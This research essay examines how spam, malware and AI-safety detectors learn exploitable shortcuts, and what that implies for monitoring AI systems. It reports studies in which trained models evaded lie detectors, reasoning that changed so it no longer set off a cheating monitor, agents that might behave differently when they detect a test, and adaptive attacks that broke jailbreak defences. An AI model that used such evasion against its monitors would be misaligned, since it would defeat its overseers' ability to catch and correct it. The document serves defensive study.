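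Written reasoning can reveal an agent's plan before the agent acts on it, but such reasoning is a conserved feature only if the model cannot do the task without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning shows. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behaviour.

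The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make these systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A monitor can also fail because the evidence it needs is no longer there, which is a different problem from relying on a shortcut. Researchers seem to have published much less on which surface cues sway monitors than on the biases of AI judges.

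### Exploitation without intent

Spammers and malware authors look for weaknesses in detectors on purpose. When developers train a model against a judge or a reward model, the training process can find the overseer's shortcuts without anyone looking for them. A common form of this training works as follows:

1. The model generates several answers to the same question.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
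3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The process repeats with the adjusted model and new questions.

If the judge scores formatted answers slightly higher, the model will produce more of them after each round of training, even if it has no goal and does not know that a judge exists. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer sent tens of thousands of test messages to find the best words, whereas training already scores every answer.

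Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. With π₀ as the original model, π as the trained one and R as the reward, the training maximises

average of R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL measures how much the two models' answers differ and β sets the penalty for that difference. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that 20% of the original model's answers are formatted, and that formatting adds 0.3 to the reward without improving the answer. With β = 1, the trained model would format 25% of its answers. With β = 0.1, it would format 83%. A small bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the trained model if the penalty is weak.

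Removing one bias may only shift the problem to another bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this effect and cites work in which training a model to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other. In the simulated spam game, the spammer similarly switched to other words whenever a retrained filter began treating the current ones as signs of spam.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when a lie detector influences the rewards. They assumed that human raters prefer a lie they do not notice. An undetected lie therefore earned 2 points, a true answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability d, lying would earn on average

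2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

which is less than the 1 point for the truth once d is above one third. But detectors miss some kinds of lie more often than others, and training can steer a model towards those. Cundy and Gleave's detector was a probe that relied to some extent on the syntax of the answer.

Training against the detector produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the training conditions. When the model learned from its own new answers, as in the four steps above, some of the trained models lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. The same method produced honest models when the detector was sufficiently accurate or the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong enough. With a different method, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so explores less, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The experiments used fairly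 small models and rewarded undetected lies by design, so these percentages are not estimates of how often commercial models lie.

The same can happen to written reasoning. Cundy and Gleave describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. A developer might therefore avoid using a monitor's verdicts in training, but Hollinsworth and colleagues note numerous incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on the reasoning of leading models.

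### Lessons from malware analysis

In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that people who evaluate AI agents should expect, as malware analysts have learned to, that the subject may adapt to being observed. Their main example is malware that misleads analysts by behaving harmlessly when it detects a sandbox.

They argue that an agent could develop similar behaviour if it works over many steps, can examine its surroundings with its tools, and is trained or selected in a way that favours appearing safe. The agent may have more clues than malware does, such as the wording of a task, the layout of the files and whether its actions seem to have real consequences. It also needs to infer only whether it is being tested.

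The article presents no new experiments. It cites research in which language models could distinguish tests from real use, and research in which models behaved normally until a trigger appeared. Aonzo and colleagues acknowledge that, because researchers deliberately created the triggered behaviour, the second group of studies shows that such behaviour is possible and can survive safety training, not that it arises by itself.

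They also stress that they are not calling AI agents malware. Malware is built to cause harm, while agents usually do useful work and may cause harm only under certain conditions, such as when their goals are badly specified or their instructions conflict. But harm is similarly hard to detect in both cases, because the same action, such as an upload to a cloud folder, can be theft or a backup.

A malware author studies each failure and writes a new version, but an AI agent has no author who wants it to escape detection. This difference in intent matters more than the article suggests, because the pressure on an agent to evade has to come mainly from training and selection, which the developer controls. A monitor that only raises alarms creates little of this pressure. The pressure is much greater if the developer retrains the agent until the alarms stop, or releases only the version that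 sets off the fewest.

Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. They also suggest giving agents realistic tools while blocking irreversible effects, treating attempts to examine the test environment as a warning sign, and repeating the tests unpredictably after deployment. Varying the environment would also help expose weaknesses in the monitor. A monitor trained on recordings from a single test environment could learn that environment's peculiarities, just as malware detectors learned which programs happened to be installed in a sandbox.

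## What the cases share and how far they predict

Only a few of these shortcuts have published evidence that attackers exploited them. In the table, "strong" means several observers saw attackers make the change and its purpose is clear. "Weak" means the purpose is inferred from the files. "None" means the published studies describe only researchers' attempts, though criminals may have discovered the same shortcut without anyone reporting it.

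| Shortcut | Who found it | Access | Use by real attackers | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent words in spam | Spammers; Lowd and Meek | Verdicts on test messages | Strong for padding, none for a systematic search | Frequent retraining |
| Addresses, ports and time-to-live in staged traffic | Mahoney and Chan; D'hooge and colleagues | The data sets | None | Real traffic, fewer features; partial |
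| Author names and structure of PDFs | Šrndić and Laskov; Xu and colleagues | Public scores | None | Training with conserved features fixed |
| Packing of Windows programs | Aghakhani and colleagues | Training data and verdicts | None | Packed benign programs in training; partial |
| Traces of the sandbox | Kaya and colleagues | Recordings | None on purpose | Recordings from real machines; partial |
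| Game text in Cylance | Skylight Cyber | Full copy | Weak | New model and parser; no published test |
| Features in Proofpoint's scoring | Pearce and Landers | Scores in mail headers | None | Rule updates, hidden scores; no published test |
| Words and structure of pages in Chrome | Liang and colleagues | Full copy | None against Chrome | A neural network, which researchers also evaded |
| Comments that call malicious code safe | Malware authors; Cloudflare | None needed | Strong for the attempt, weak for its success | Removing comments, further checks |
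| Author names and false notes on code | Shahriar and colleagues; Liu and Gao | Verdicts | None | Checking notes separately; partial |
| Formatting and length in AI judges | Soumik | Verdicts | None by criminals | Partial |
| Refusal sentences in safety classifiers | Feng and colleagues | Full copy | None | Switching off internal components |
| Instructions picked up by lie-detecting probes | von Klinski and colleagues | Full access to the model | None | Contrasting examples, for known cues |

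The evidence for padded spam includes a January 2004 estimate by the SpamBayes developer Anthony Baxter. In a report carried by the mailing list Information Security News, he said that at least half of the spam he still looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. Until shortly before, he had seen one or two such messages a week.

The evidence of criminal use is strongest for crude changes that need no access to the detector. There is little or no sign that criminals have used the kinds of attacks researchers built with a full copy of the detector. Criminals may rarely need to study a detector so closely. But outsiders also notice a page of random words much more easily than nine well-chosen ones, so careful evasion is probably more common than the record shows.

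### From cheap labels to the next shortcut

Most of the cases follow a common sequence:

1. Engineers gather labels cheaply, from volunteers, staged attacks or the verdicts of other detectors.
2. The detector learns a property that goes with the labels and that an attacker can change at little cost.
3. The standard test uses data from the same source, so it does not reveal the problem.
4. Someone who has the data, a copy of the model, its scores or its verdicts finds the shortcut.
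5. The defenders remove it, and the detector starts to rely on something else.

The second step does not always lead to the same shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that training data often contain too little information to separate a relevant property from an accidental one. Even models that differ only in the random numbers used in training can then learn different shortcuts, so a weakness in one may not exist in another. If an accidental pattern in the data is strong enough, however, every model may learn it.

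*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) studied network traffic collected at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The researchers used Trustee, the tool that translates a model into a decision tree, on four models, and the top parts of all four trees were identical. The models seemed to rely on time-to-live, because almost every machine that generated benign traffic had the same value. When the researchers collected new data without this pattern, all the models relied instead on the initial window size, the amount of data a machine announces it can accept at first. After another round of data collection, no obvious shortcut remained, although the researchers could not rule out others.

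This is the clearest case of a repair that shifted a detector's reliance from one feature to another. The result is still fairly encouraging, because no obvious new shortcut appeared after the second repair. The researchers could make repeated repairs because they controlled how the traffic was generated, which is rarely possible with data about real attacks.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) gives a particularly simple demonstration of the third step. A classifier given only word counts, which don't capture what the code does, still scored highly on the usual tests for finding vulnerable code. Roy and Minu cite a survey of 91 studies of intrusion detection for connected devices. The survey attributed near-perfect scores to unbalanced data and biased evaluation instead of real detection ability.

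Developers can interrupt the sequence here by looking for shortcuts themselves. *Facade* (2024) describes a detector for insiders who misuse their access to a company's systems. It learns by telling apart real pairs of an action and its context from artificial pairs that the developers created. A cookie or browser identifier in a web request can reveal whose action it was, and a model can use that to recognise the artificial pairs without learning anything about misuse. The developers built such a model to demonstrate the problem, and it separated the pairs perfectly but was useless for security. They also devised a test that detects some shortcuts of this kind, but not all.

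Several cases depart from the sequence:

- **Cylance:** The shortcut probably came from an earlier repair, which was meant to stop false alarms on games.
- **Staged network traffic:** Researchers found the artefacts in the data, and there is no sign that intruders exploited them.
- **Sandbox recordings:** Malware authors misled the detectors by accident, when they made their programs stop early in a sandbox.
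- **Language models for triage:** Nobody may have gathered any labelled attacks. The associations can come from general training, or from the operator's instructions, as when Litvak told models to compare domains.
- **Requests that provoke a refusal:** The weakness comes from safety training and the handling of refusals, not from a learned link with harmless files.
- **Reward models:** Training can find the weakness without a person looking for it.

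The last step also has exceptions, since a repair does not always create a new weakness. The copy of PDFrate with yes-or-no features withstood every disguise the automated search produced, and switching off the refusal shortcut in safety classifiers hardly affected their other judgements. However, testing a repaired detector against the old attack cannot rule out a new weakness.

### Four premises

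The argument from these cases to language-model triage and AI monitors needs four premises:

1. The system relies on cues that cost little to change.
2. Someone, or some process, searches for those cues.
3. The search gets enough feedback to find them.
4. Repairs come too slowly to prevent serious harm.

If all four premises hold, the system will do worse in use than in its tests until someone repairs it. The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

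### Do they rely on cheap cues?

There is good evidence that AI judges, safety classifiers and probes rely on shortcut features. Changing the formatting, adding a refusal or keeping the instruction constant altered their performance considerably.

The evidence for triage is more mixed. A false assurance nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's detection of vulnerable files but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.5, and Thornton found almost no effect from misleading comments. Researchers have published too little about how surface cues affect monitors that read an agent's actions to support a conclusion.

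Better models may rely less on shortcut features, but size alone does not ensure this. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers they had trained from language models of different sizes. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than fifty times the size of another was easier to fool. The attack added short, specially calculated strings, which may exploit quirks of a model's weights instead of shortcuts. The largest models were also small by current standards.

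*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an opponent designed to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, though its training used less than 14% as much computing power. A system can therefore perform well on ordinary inputs and still have severe weaknesses. Only tests of a particular malware-analysis system can show whether this is true of it.

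Letting a model reason for longer may also help, and Howe and colleagues cite evidence that it can reliably improve robustness. But longer reasoning made little difference in one experiment in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which an attacker kept rewording requests for harmful help. The researchers blamed their scoring, because the attacker often began by removing the harmful intent, and the grader could then count an answer as a successful attack even if it no longer broke the model's rules.

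### Does anything search, and does it get feedback?

Criminals have certainly started to write text aimed at language models, but the repeated copying of FRUITSHELL's comment suggests imitation more than a search for weaknesses. Finding a weakness also has to be worth the effort. Graham-Cumming once tested a way to weaken a spam filter by sending it messages that each contained one invented word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 ordinary spams delivered, about 3,400 for each. The weakness was real, but spammers would not have had much reason to exploit it.

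The search for weaknesses in AI monitors is different because the system being trained or checked may exploit them. The FAR.AI essay rates that system's incentive to exploit a model as high when the model supplies its training signal, as a reward model does. For tools that only audit the finished system, it rates the incentive as medium and the ability as low. These ratings are the writers' judgements, but Cundy and Gleave's experiments support the high rating, since some models learned to evade a lie detector that influenced their rewards.

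According to the essay, a model trained without the monitor in its reward still faces some pressure to evade it if developers use the monitor's verdicts to stop a training run or change its settings. Researchers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on a test set have the same problem. A system that has long-term aims and knows it is being evaluated might also try to pass a final check, but it would have to do so without trial and error and perhaps without knowing which tests to expect.

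Feedback may be the easiest thing for a defender to restrict. Graham-Cumming advised mail providers to withhold anything that told spammers whether a message had arrived, including delivery failure notices and error messages. An operator of a triage system can likewise keep its scores and explanations private. But an attacker can often rent the same commercial language model and practise on that. This practice may mislead the attacker, because the operator's instructions can change a model's verdicts drastically, as they did in Litvak's phishing tests.

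In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who do get feedback and adapt. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

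The experiment is strong evidence against trusting tests that use a fixed set of old attacks. It is weaker evidence about what criminals will achieve, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take in practice.

A model in training gets more feedback than almost any criminal if the monitor's scores are part of its reward. Once deployed, an agent may get no feedback, because an alarm can go to a person without the agent learning of it. The premise that an evader gets feedback from the detector is therefore well supported for reward models, but much less so for monitors that developers keep separate from training.

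### How fast do repairs come?

Retraining worked well against padded spam, at least until spammers found new words. Howe and colleagues found that it also helps language-model classifiers. They repeatedly attacked a model, added the inputs that fooled it to its training data and trained it again. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from more than 90% to less than 20%.

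They then compared how much computing power each side needs. If D is what the defender spends on this training and A is what the attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time, their trend lines amount to

A = k · Dˢ

with a constant k for each model and an exponent s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the budget would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. If both sides doubled their budgets, the attacker would come out ahead. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so defence might eventually become cheaper if that trend continued. The largest model in this comparison had about 12 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the trend extends to the far larger models in use today.

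The repairs also worked only partly when the attack changed. The larger models kept most of their protection when the hostile string moved from the end of a message to a point near the end, but no model kept its protection reliably when the string moved to the beginning. The string's position would make no difference to a spam filter that scores single words.

Most organisations that use language models for triage cannot retrain them, so a false association inside the model may persist until the provider's next release, or longer. But they can change the surrounding system themselves, perhaps in an afternoon, by removing comments or having a person review the model's refusals.

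### How a monitored model differs from a spammer

Unlike a mail provider dealing with a spammer, an AI developer can retrain the monitored model, decide what information it receives and stop it from seeing the monitor's verdicts. This control is the greatest advantage a monitor has over a spam filter, but it becomes a disadvantage if the developer uses it to train the model until the alarms stop.

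The monitored model also faces different pressure than a criminal does. A spammer gives up when evasion costs more than it earns. Training will reinforce behavior that raises the reward even slightly, whether or not anybody gains from the result. But the FAR.AI essay points out that the adversary may in practice be a "relatively stupid optimization process". Such a process won't invent a news story or bribe an employee to get past a monitor.

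Another difference is that a monitor may have learned from much the same text as the model it watches, or may even be a copy of it. The two might then share blind spots, so that the model makes errors the monitor cannot recognise. A model might also be unusually good at predicting what a copy of itself will accept. The four UCSB models learned a common shortcut, which makes shared blind spots credible, though those models had learned from one small data set. The evidence on judges is mixed, since Soumik found no consistent preference for answers from a judge's own family of models. Using a monitor from another developer should reduce the risk, but probably less than using a fully independent one would, because large models learn from similar public text.

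Finally, many organisations use the same few language models. A passage that misleads a popular model could work against thousands of customers, just as one list of innocent words could work against everyone who shared a mail filter. This gives attackers more reason to search for such passages, but it also lets the provider protect every customer with one fix if it learns of the flaw. Sharing a model matters less where customers use different instructions and additional checks.

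### Do the older lessons carry over?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the most pessimistic published view in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (first titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). They argue that a decade of work failed to make even simple classifiers robust, and that language models make the task harder in three ways. Researchers cannot define success precisely, because no formula determines whether an answer is harmful. They cannot search all possible attacks, because almost any text is allowed. They cannot evaluate defences well, partly because providers change their models without notice and partly because researchers often use other language models as judges.

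Only some of this applies to triage. One of Rando and colleagues' examples of a clearly defined problem is a spam message that passes as safe, and a malicious file that passes as harmless is just as clearly defined. The unlimited choice of inputs is not new to security either, since attackers could always add a megabyte of unused bytes. The difficulty of evaluation applies fully. An organisation that tested its triage model in spring may be using a different model by autumn without knowing it.

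More of the argument applies to monitors. It is often hard to tell whether an agent's action was deceptive or just mistaken, and researchers who let a language model decide may reproduce its biases. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can score almost perfectly because it resembles the judge that grades it.

One opposing view they discuss is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may generally be true in the average case but see little progress in the worst case. Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the task. A spam filter that improves from 95% to 99% is far more useful, even if a determined spammer can still get through. A monitor meant to stop one catastrophic action gains much less from a better average.

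Nicholas Carlini drew a similar lesson for alignment researchers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Carlini showed that changing one character in the evaluation code reduced a published image defence to 5% accuracy. By then, the field had produced some nine thousand papers on one narrow problem and made little progress. Carlini conceded that text might be easier to defend than images because it offers fewer possible inputs, but thought that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. Carlini advised researchers to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first. The FAR.AI essay similarly favours methods that tolerate a vulnerable helper over attempts to make every helper robust.

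These three warnings are not fully independent. Carlini also co-wrote the papers by Rando and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers too. Carlini and Tramèr's experience of breaking defences is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but they should not count as three separate findings.

Other writers expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that language models are good at detection but poor at deception. Maschmeyer cites a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets but succeeded against only a few. The attackers relied mostly on known tools, which well-equipped defenders can detect.

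This is a reasonable argument about large intrusions, but it does little to counter the argument from shortcuts. Deceiving a learned detector can require little creativity. In Lowd and Meek's tests, adding a well-chosen list of words far more common in ordinary English than in spam got half of the blocked spam through. Maschmeyer also expects detectors to improve with more data, but more data from the same source can leave a shortcut in place. For AI monitors, a general weakness at deception would be reassuring only if it lasted, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening.

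The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also describe a possible long-term advantage for defenders. In the latter, this advantage would follow a period of openings for attackers. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* extends the hope to preventing the theft of AI models. All of this could be true even if every learned detector had shortcuts, because AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws. But the National Academies say the advantage depends on sustained investment and coordination, and Maschmeyer says it depends on how promptly organisations install repairs, which bureaucracy often still determines.
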